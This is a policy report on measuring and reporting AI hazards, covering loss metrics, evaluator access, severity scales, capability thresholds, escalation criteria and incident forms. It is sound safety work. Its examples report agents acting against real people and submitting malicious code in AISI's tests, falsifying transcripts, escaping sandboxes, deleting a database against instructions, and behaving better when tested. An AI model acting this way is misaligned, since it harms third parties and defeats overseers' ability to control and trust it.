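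The test text is harder to standardise. OpenAI uses code from its own internal codebase, and code is generally more predictable than prose. Pachocki admits that this code is a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. It may also favour OpenAI's recent models if earlier ones helped to write it. Anthropic's losses, which fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, come from different data in different units, so they do not show that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

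A common text would also have to stay secret. NIST's method could work here, but only if companies let an outsider run their unreleased models.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it is a poor basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

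| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that a company could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, and then make up the difference with reinforcement learning. This would cost the company almost nothing, because customers do not choose a product for its low loss. To lower its capability score, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

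His last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model grew larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often recognised it was being tested, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

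However, stronger pretrained models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

The first objection applies only to using loss as the sole limit, which OpenAI did not propose. Pachocki lists the same weakness, and Altman and Brockman want other evaluations alongside perplexity. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The remaining dispute is mostly about which number should trigger a pause. Loss can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, when a company can still decide not to continue. The capability index is more informative about the finished model, but it is not yet neutral. Anthropic tested its own models in their best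 internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the 3-point lead of Fable 5.2 over GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect that difference.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows what loss a perfect predictor would achieve on a given text. If that loss were 0.60 for OpenAI's code, the improvement from 0.761 to 0.732 would have closed 18 per cent of the remaining gap. If it were 0.70, the same improvement would have closed nearly half. Equal reductions in loss may therefore represent very different gains in ability.

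Neither loss nor perplexity measures hazard. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.248 to 0.237 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which indicates a stronger model, but the corresponding Mythos models became much less likely to use resources outside Anthropic's test sandbox. Perplexity also does not reflect an agent's permissions or the people who might stop it. At most, testers can use it as a warning that a model may have abilities they do not yet have a test for.

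### Who may measure

Checking whether a company has made its loss look worse, or testing a model before its release, requires access that outsiders rarely have. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that this access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted content.

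Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research non-profit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

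Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, and bars them from holding shares in the company they assess. But both companies choose their own evaluators, which critics quoted by Reuters see as a threat to independence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

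METR's first large study under this arrangement shows why. Its staff spent August to October at Anthropic examining how much AI speeds up the company's research. They concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A German translation of the study, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's account of the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this study, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

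Access of this kind makes results better informed but not reproducible, because another laboratory cannot repeat a measurement without seeing the data. METR, which is present at both companies, could partly remedy this by applying the same procedure to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This would remove differences between testers from the comparison, provided that both companies gave METR similar access and let it publish the same figures. A second team would still have to repeat some of the work to find out how much the results depended on METR.

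## Severity levels and capability thresholds

Officials may not know how to respond to a measurement even when two laboratories agree on it. Severity levels address this by tying a range of results to a word such as "serious", and often to an action. Defining a level requires choosing a quantity, such as money lost or people hurt, and setting boundaries. If an event can cause several kinds of harm, the definition also needs a rule for combining the harms.

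Severity levels discard information about how events within a level differ. On the MIT scale described below, any financial loss between $10,000 and $1 million is Level 2. The database agent's deletions would therefore be Level 2 whether they cost the company $11,000 or $900,000, but Level 1 if they cost $9,000. Grouping losses this way is acceptable only if every event within a level calls for roughly the same response.

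### Classes of actual and potential harm

The OECD grades both incidents and hazards by how serious the harm is or could be.

| Harm | If it has happened | If it plausibly could |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm on the OECD's list | AI incident | AI hazard |
| A death; serious harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious AI incident | Serious AI hazard |
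| Disruption of a community or society that may test or exceed its capacity to cope | AI disaster | Serious AI hazard |

Potential disasters have no separate class, so a condition that could kill one person gets the same label as one that could paralyse a country. Perset and Aranda also let each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious, and note that smaller hazards can accumulate into a serious one. The definition of a disaster depends on the victims' resources as well as the damage, so the same power failure might be a disaster on a small island and a serious incident in a large country.

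The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates each of its ten types of harm on a finer scale, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the scale has quantifiable criteria to make ratings more objective. The table shows four of the categories, in the version MIT FutureTech gave to experts in a survey on AI risks.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
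|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
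| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on over 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse |

The severity levels cover uneven ranges. Level 3 ends at 99 deaths, while Level 4 runs to a million. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between Levels 4 and 5. Election interference is rated "minor", the same as a $10,000 loss, but Mylius says that the levels are meant only to rank harms within a category.

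The scales also label the same harm differently. One death makes an event a serious incident for the OECD but only "substantial" for MIT. Numbers help with consistency. Mylius found that the Tracker's language model disagreed with human ratings less often in quantitative categories than in descriptive ones. The Tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study.

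### Degrees of loss of control

An agent can escape its operator's control long before it hurts anyone, so a scale of deaths and dollars may register the problem late. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation company Apollo Research, instead grade loss of control on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

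- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, meaning human extinction.

Stix and colleagues derived these degrees by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature on axes from 0 to 100. They used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so the second axis probably adds less information than it seems to. They describe the axes as arbitrary and the boundaries as inexact.

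The scheme does bring some order to definitions of loss of control, which differ widely. A US bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, which would cover AISI's July tests. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, which would exclude those tests. Stix and colleagues would class the tests as a deviation, their lowest degree. But that degree covers everything from a nuisance to a failure just short of a national emergency, so it is too broad to rank the events that happen now.

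Stix and colleagues' account of what precedes loss of control is closer to the idea of a hazardous state. They describe society as being in a "state of vulnerability" when AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something such as a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction triggers it. They do not grade this state. They recommend that policymakers focus on where a system operates, what its surroundings allow it to do and what permissions it has, because researchers still understand the roles of capability and propensity poorly.

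### Company capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. It is based on what a model could enable, so a model can cross it without harming anyone. A crude hiring tool far below the threshold can still harm thousands of applicants.

Biological weapons are a good test of whether companies' thresholds match, because all three companies below have a threshold for them. The table paraphrases the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic rewrote its own in 2026, so any mapping between the policies needs version dates.

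| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Substantial help for a moderately resourced state weapons programme |
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for novices to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Critical": enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle without a human |
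| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None |

The lower thresholds describe roughly the same concern, but a model could cross one without crossing the others. A model that could help people make a weapon but not use it might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, which includes using the weapon. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, and therefore on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. The higher thresholds do not correspond, since a state programme and a lone expert need different kinds of help.

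The companies' decisions in 2025 are also hard to compare. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High". Both acted as a precaution, without establishing that the model had crossed the threshold. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which it sets below the threshold. These labels reflect each company's caution as well as its model's ability. To rank the models, a regulator would have to run the same tests on all three.

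### When an incident should cross borders

Governments also need to know which incidents to raise with other countries. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviews California's SB 53, the EU AI Act, the EU Code of Practice and practice in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. It narrows 27 candidate criteria to eight that are relevant, have precedents and seem feasible to apply with the information available early on. The paper arranges these in a flowchart with three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard.

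An assessor first asks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Three kinds of event then lead to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm:

- a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed containment;
- the developer has no confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down.

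For any other event, the assessor checks for related incidents with a common cause. These count together if they occur within about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 days for a similar kind of deployment, or 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. The incident or cluster escalates if it reaches Level 4 or 5 on the MIT scale in any category.

Lesser harm can still escalate if it crosses borders or has permanent consequences for other countries. Gomez and colleagues express permanence as a number *D*, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). Since nobody knows *D* at the start, the first decision uses the highest value consistent with the evidence. At the last step, a near miss triggers an alert if the averted harm would have reached Level 4 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries.

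MIT FutureTech's figures make the severity test very demanding. An accident that killed 99 people would be Level 3, and the flowchart could exclude it if its consequences stayed within one country.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases, varying details such as the number of countries affected.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
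| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people, including minors, without consent | Escalate |
| An agent platform, Moltbook, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| An agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot; AI's role was unknown | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
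| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate |
| The Pravda network planted disinformation for AI developers to train on | Escalate |

The reasons given for the outcomes are less consistent. In one passage, Gomez and colleagues say that the Grok case escalated on severity once they counted the images together. In another, they say that neither this case nor the psychological harm case reached Level 4, and that spread across borders decided the outcome of both. They also propose no excluded domains, yet they discard the military case because of an exclusion. Ten cases are a small sample, and the researchers accept that other assessors might have judged them differently.

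The study's most convincing findings are about gaps in the criteria. Both the Grok case and the psychological harm scored Level 3 in several categories, but the flowchart has no rule for adding categories together. The scale also does not adjust for vulnerable victims, so an image of a child gets the same level as an image of an adult.

Psychological harm poses a further problem because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A chatbot with users worldwide would always meet the test for spreading harm, so officials would have to escalate it permanently or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. This would need a common baseline, but OpenAI counts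 users with risk factors, while Anthropic has counted conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

Evidence of large-scale manipulation is often found outside AI companies. Three of the four incidents in the Russian cluster left no meaningful signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors made the connection, in some cases years later, after even a 90-day window would have closed.

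Existing rules on loss of control mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, and a developer may never see that harm. The immediate trigger avoids this problem but is hard to apply. In the case of the agent that attacked a maintainer, nobody had identified the operator or the model, so no developer could have confirmed its own ability to intervene. Under a literal reading of the trigger, the case should have been escalated, but it received only an alert.

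### The July tests by actual and potential harm

AISI's July tests show how far a rating can move when an assessor considers what might have happened. If the software maintainer had approved the agent's malicious code, a few companies might have spent $50,000 removing it, a Level 2 outcome. The theft of 200,000 people's data would have been Level 3, and losses above $100 million through a widely used project would have been Level 4.

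| Scheme | Actual harm | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | No incident, unless the limited effects count as harm | AI hazard or serious AI hazard |
| MIT scale | Level 1 | Level 2 to 4 |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation, or bounded if losses reached the national threshold |
| Gomez and colleagues | No escalation | Alert at Level 4, otherwise discard |

On the MIT scale, the two ratings differ by one to three levels. In money, that could be the difference between less than $10,000 and more than $100 million. Other countries would receive an alert only if the assessor believed the higher estimate, because every other step of the flowchart leads towards discarding the case. An older scale in the AI Incident Database does not show the difference, because its "severe" level covers both people who were killed and people who were almost killed.

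Assessors who rate potential harm therefore have to state which protections they assumed had failed. A reasonable convention would be to remove only the control that worked, in this case the maintainer's refusal. AISI's staff would then still have noticed the unusual traffic and stopped the agents, although code already in circulation might have kept doing damage. Assuming that every protection failed would push almost any hacking attempt towards Level 4. INES limits this inflation by capping near misses at Level 3, but the MIT scale has no such cap.

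### Why levels cannot be averaged

Levels are ordinal, so they show the order of ranks but not the distance between them. Suppose one company's agents cause two losses of $50 million, both Level 3, and another's cause one loss of $5,000 (Level 1) and one of $5 billion (Level 4). The first company has the higher average level, 3 against 2.5, even though the second company's total losses are 50 times as large.

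Averaging across categories also requires choosing how much weight to give each one. If a medical chatbot's advice leads to one death but no data loss, the incident is Level 3 for physical harm and Level 1 for privacy. If an office assistant exposes the records of two million people but injures nobody, the incident is Level 1 for physical harm and Level 4 for privacy.

| Weights | Medical chatbot | Office assistant | Worse score |
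|---|---|---|---|
| Physical 50%, privacy 50% | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 | Office assistant |
| Physical 70%, privacy 30% | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 | Medical chatbot |

Both sets of weights are defensible. Equal weights favour no kind of harm over another, and the second set gives priority to life. The facts are the same in both rows, so an analyst who published only the average would be presenting a value judgement as a measurement.

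It is safer to calculate with quantities and convert the result to a level at the end. Gomez and colleagues give such a formula for overall damage, *I* = (*C* × *N* × *D*) + *C*ᵣ, where *C* is the cost per affected person or organisation, *N* is the number affected, *D* is the irreversible share and *C*ᵣ is the cost of reaching a workable new state. If a failure costs 1,000 customers $200 each, half of it unrecoverable, and repairs cost $50,000, the total is $150,000, or Level 2 for financial loss. They intend the formula as background, not as a tool for quick decisions. It also needs a price for every harm, and some harms, such as a stolen election, have no agreed price.

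### A headline level or a profile

MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level that applied in any category. This rule needs no weights, and it makes sense for deciding whom to alert urgently, because a severe privacy breach is just as severe when nobody is injured. But an event at Level 3 in five categories gets the same overall level as an event at Level 3 in only one, which is how the Grok images could fall below the severity threshold.

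A profile keeps the category scores separate. It could also include some of the 11 dimensions of harm that Perset and Aranda list, such as reversibility, geographic scale and whether effects accumulate. Two countries with different priorities could then rank the same events differently. But an official with an hour to decide may not have time to weigh a dozen scores, and a company could draw attention to the most flattering one.

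A single level also hides uncertainty. In its survey, MIT FutureTech asked experts to divide 100 points among the five levels for each of 24 risks. An assessor could do the same for one event, for example by giving the July tests 50 points for Level 2, 35 for Level 3 and 15 for Level 4. Readers would then see that severe harm was unlikely but possible, which "Level 2" alone would conceal and "up to Level 4" would exaggerate.

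Runway reports already combine the two approaches, giving the crew a code and including the observations behind it for anyone who wants to check. An AI report could similarly headline the highest actual and highest potential levels separately, with the full profile underneath. For the July tests, the headlines would be "actual 1, potential 2 to 4", followed by the assumption about which control had failed. This is clumsier than a single number, but an official who saw only "1" would have little reason to ask how the next test was set up.

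## What a hazard or incident report contains

A severity level is one entry in a report. An official who sees "actual 1, potential 2 to 4" for the July tests still needs to know which models took part, what they could access and what stopped them. The OECD's list of report fields has broad international backing, and ISO and IEC are turning it into a standard. However, someone filing a report can complete every mandatory field without identifying the AI system.

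### How the OECD chose its fields

Perset and colleagues began with four existing schemes: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal for product recalls and its AI news monitor. Together these contained 88 criteria for describing a system, a product or an incident. The OECD kept 10 because they appeared in at least three of the four schemes, and another 19 because they added essential details missing from the first 10. The drafters therefore chose about two-thirds of the final 29 fields by judging what was essential.

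| Subject | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata, such as title and date | 14 | 9 |
| Harm | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 88 | 29 |

The OECD kept only six of the 30 technical candidates on data, models and tasks. That makes sense for a form that anyone should be able to fill in, since someone harmed by a chatbot seldom knows how its developer trained it. But the selection method was also likely to miss fields about testing, such as the number of runs. None of the four schemes exists to record tests, so such a field had little chance of appearing in three of them.

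The OECD's reporting format has only seven mandatory fields: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the system's name and version are optional. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to simplify reporting, but they allow organisations that adopt the framework to extend it. A regulator could therefore require the version number and still use the OECD's format.

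Many fields offer fixed options, which make reports easier to compare, but reporters enter the system's name and version as free text. One reporter might write "Mythos 5", another "Claude Mythos 5" and a third the name of a product that contains it. Software that counts reports per model could treat these as three systems.

### The draft international standard

*Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, gives the original reason for a standard, which is that countries would otherwise probably develop separate formats and companies that operate internationally would have to comply with each. According to the notice, more than 60 experts worked on the OECD's framework and 44 countries approved it by consensus.

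Garris presented the working draft of the standard, ISO/IEC 25870, at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The draft has 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and "other". Incident information, which describes the harm, is the largest category. The drafters want the standard to complement existing forms in other fields. They have compared it with reports on software vulnerabilities, medical devices and unsafe consumer products, and with the requirements of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53.

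The project started in July 2025. In June 2026, its ISO/IEC catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, still listed it at stage 20.00, the stage for newly registered projects, although a working group had prepared a draft. The text must still become a committee draft, a draft international standard and a final draft before publication. The October 2027 target leaves little spare time, since the ballot at one of these stages lasted 12 weeks for a related standard on logging.

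The draft does not specify how to run a reporting system, who should own it, which events require a report, who must make one or who should receive it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat such questions as institutional design and offer a framework with seven dimensions, including the policy goal and who submits reports. The committee has good reason to leave these choices to governments, whose laws on duties and deadlines already differ. But a shared format will not make countries' totals comparable if they collect reports on different kinds of event.

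### Reporting a condition before any event

The ISO/IEC draft covers near misses but not hazardous states in which nothing has happened yet, such as that of the database agent before its first wrongful deletion. The OECD's form accepts hazards, because its severity field includes "hazard" and "serious hazard" as options. But the company must then choose a type of harm that has not occurred, and has nothing to enter for the money lost or the number of people affected.

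Dates are a bigger problem. The OECD's form has a field for the date of first known occurrence, which suits an event, but a hazard state continues over time. The agent became hazardous when the company gave it permission to delete records, and it will remain so until someone restricts the permission or fixes the agent. A reader who finds the report a year later cannot tell from the date whether the hazard still exists. Runway reports avoid this by expiring within eight hours.

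The form also has no field for how often the agent has worked without trouble. The closest field is breadth of deployment, with options from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors and countries. The answer would be "narrow deployment" whether a company used the agent 1,000 times a week or once a month.

### A report on the July tests

The table describes the July tests using the fields of the OECD's form, except those that add little here. Asterisks mark mandatory fields. The entries come from AISI's public summary. AISI also published a 35-page technical report, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

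| OECD field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title* | Unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing |
| Description* | In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations |
| How the AI system relates to the incident* | Direct cause; human error (misconfigured prompts) |
| Submitter* | AISI, a government body |
| Supporting material* | Public summary and technical report |
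| Severity* | Hazard, or incident if the limited effects count as harm |
| Type of harm* | None found; potentially economic or property |
| Date of first known occurrence | 25 July 2026 |
| Country | UK for the tests; the summary does not give the targets' countries |
| Name and version | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with no more precise version |
| Developer and deployer | Anthropic and OpenAI; AISI |
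| Quantification of harm | **Empty** |
| Affected stakeholders | Open-source maintainers and GitHub users, as targets |
| Interaction of several AI systems | Yes: later agents used accounts and files that an earlier one had left |
| Autonomy level | High, with no human in the loop |
| Actions taken | Ended all runs; worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and notify users |
| Steps to reproduce | **Empty** |

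Only two of these fields are empty, but some of the completed ones could mislead. Type of harm is mandatory and has no option for "none", so a database's count of harms could include an economic harm that nobody suffered. The submitter field has options for government bodies, developers, users and affected people, but none for an organisation that tests another company's model. If AISI chose "government or regulatory body", a reader might assume it was reporting on someone else's tests.

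The form also has no field for the date of detection. The agents' out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. That three-day gap is more informative about the setup than the hour AISI then took to contain the activity, because it indicates how long an agent could act unnoticed.

Another laboratory that was deciding whether to give Mythos 5 internet access would need further details, for which the OECD has no dedicated fields.

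| What a later reader would need | What AISI's summary provides |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | A virtual machine with open internet access, so that agents could download tools |
| Safeguards | Developers' cyber filters off; agents isolated from AISI's other systems; no monitor built to watch the runs |
| Instructions | No specific instruction to avoid social engineering or limit internet use; misconfigured prompts in some runs |
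| Number of runs | 122 in total: 43 with Mythos 5, 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 with five other models |
| Limits on each run | **Not given** |
| What stopped the agents | The maintainer's refusal, a member of the public's caution, and AISI's response to unusual traffic |
| Whether the hazardous state continues | AISI stopped the tests and is restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring |

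AISI disclosed most of this information, but the OECD's form has no place for it except the description and "additional information" fields. Other reporters might leave it out, and nobody could search for every incident that involved open internet access and no live monitor. Researchers also need these details. Järviniemi and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation in simulation, which an outsider could not do from the form alone.

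### What a registry of agent incidents adds

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a catalogue of 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Its fields are designed for agents and include the kind of system, its autonomy, what triggered the event, whether the agent itself acted, and which safeguards were in place. The researchers mark a fact as unknown if the source does not mention it, so that readers do not mistake a missing detail for evidence that, say, no safeguard existed.

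Tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 of them (80 per cent) the source contains no information on whether safeguards worked. Better fields alone will not fill these gaps, because news stories and security advisories seldom contain such details. The operator or developer has to supply them.

The registry also separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, which the registry counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry records this as demonstrated capability because nobody had documented any harm to a customer.

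Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. Excluding a single research website, none of whose 75 records involved harm, raises the share to 31 per cent. Because the overall figure depends heavily on who publishes, the registry's field for how an event came to light would be a useful addition to an official form. It distinguishes, for example, between an attack, a researcher's demonstration and a failure with no attacker.

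Forms can also use different scales for the same field. Kumar and colleagues class the Replit agent as semi-autonomous, the third of their four levels, because it issued commands without approval but was working on a task a user had delegated. The July agents would probably get the same label, but on the OECD's scale they belong at the highest level, which covers systems that act with no human in the loop. A database that combined the two sources would need to convert one scale into the other.

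A second person reviewed every record in the registry but could see the existing labels, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree on the labels. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### What reporters know on the first day

The registry's staff fill in its fields from published sources. Sidhu and colleagues instead propose a template for the people who report incidents, along with principles for using it. They compare the approaches of the European Commission, the OECD and the research centre CSET, and find that the three differ even on basic entries.

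The Commission's draft template has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident, but does not define "end". For the July tests, the end could be 28 July, when AISI stopped the runs, or later, when GitHub removed what the agent had left behind. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

The three also identify the AI system differently. The Commission asks for a product's number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. These suit a product on the market better than a model in a test configuration that is not on sale. CSET proposes technical documents such as system cards, while the OECD puts more emphasis on how and where people use the system. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such differences to a lack of agreement about what reports are for. A report that only flags a case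 for investigation needs much less detail than one that analysts will use to work out the cause.

Staged reports could serve both purposes. The Commission's approach requires only a likely cause at first and leaves the root cause to a final report. The same reasoning could apply to which fields are mandatory on the first day. An operator can look up the model version, tools, permissions and active safeguards at once, while the number of people harmed may take months to establish. For agents, the OECD's form reverses the order that this suggests, since it requires the type of harm immediately and leaves the version optional.

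### What system logs would supply

Operators can answer many of these questions only if they kept records as the system ran. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets common requirements for such records. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that it reached the final draft stage in spring 2026 but was not yet a finished standard that June. Smith expects it and a European standard, which was at an earlier stage, to support compliance with the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules.

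The ISO/IEC draft that went to ballot in November 2025 describes the possible parts of a log entry: a time, a source, a code for the type of event, the content and a priority. A high-priority entry might record that the database agent deleted customer record 20771 at 14:07:32 on 3 December, while merging duplicates during job 418. An investigator could use a series of such entries to work out when the trouble began, what the agent did next and when a person stepped in.

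The draft's list of triggers includes software errors, unusual inputs, attacks, unwanted bias, changes in the model's behaviour over time and human intervention. It also includes users' requests and their outcomes. An operator that logged every request, rather than only errors, could count the jobs that went well and so supply the exposure figure that the OECD's form lacks.

However, organisations choose which events to log according to risk, so they may miss a hazard they have not thought of. No heading in the list of triggers refers specifically to an agent exceeding its authority. AISI had not expected its agents to target real people, and a log based on the risks it had foreseen might have omitted the relevant actions. The draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. It also requires them to document and justify how they choose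 events, which would let a regulator look for gaps before anything goes wrong.

An operator should also keep the log where the agent cannot edit it, because agents falsified parts of some transcripts in the Hugging Face case. The draft permits this by allowing the logging component to be outside the AI system. Even a secure log of selected events would contain less than the record Bouke proposes, which has a row for every attempt.

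### Reports made before any event

Some of the details missing from incident forms already appear in documents that developers publish when they release a model. A system card describes a model's tested abilities, behaviour and safeguards. It can report a hazardous state directly, for example by giving the rate of sandbox escapes in testing, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

System cards work best for comparing models from the same developer. Anthropic gave several Claude models the same sandbox test, so readers can compare the rates for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Comparing models from different developers is much harder, because each developer decides which results to publish, and test conditions may differ even on a shared benchmark.

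STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses this last problem. They consulted 23 experts in developing it, and it initially covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It specifies what developers should disclose about each test, including how the test relates to a threat, which version of the model they tested, how they tried to bring out its full ability and how people performed on the same questions.

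Suppose a model has a 25 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt per question will report a score of about 25 per cent. Another developer that gives the same model four independent attempts, and counts a question as correct if any of them succeeds, will report 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 per cent. A reader who knows the number of attempts will not conclude that one model is far more dangerous than the other. Disclosing such details under STREAM therefore helps readers judge whether two results are comparable, although STREAM does not require developers to run the same test.

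The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework covers a company's practices rather than a particular model. The OECD launched it in February 2025 to track how developers apply a G7 code of conduct, and issued version 2.0 in May 2026. Companies take part voluntarily and describe practices such as how they identify risks and manage incidents. A regulator can learn from these answers whether two companies both test for dangerous capabilities before release, but not whose model is more hazardous. The tests may also differ greatly in size, with one company running 20 prompts and the other 20,000.

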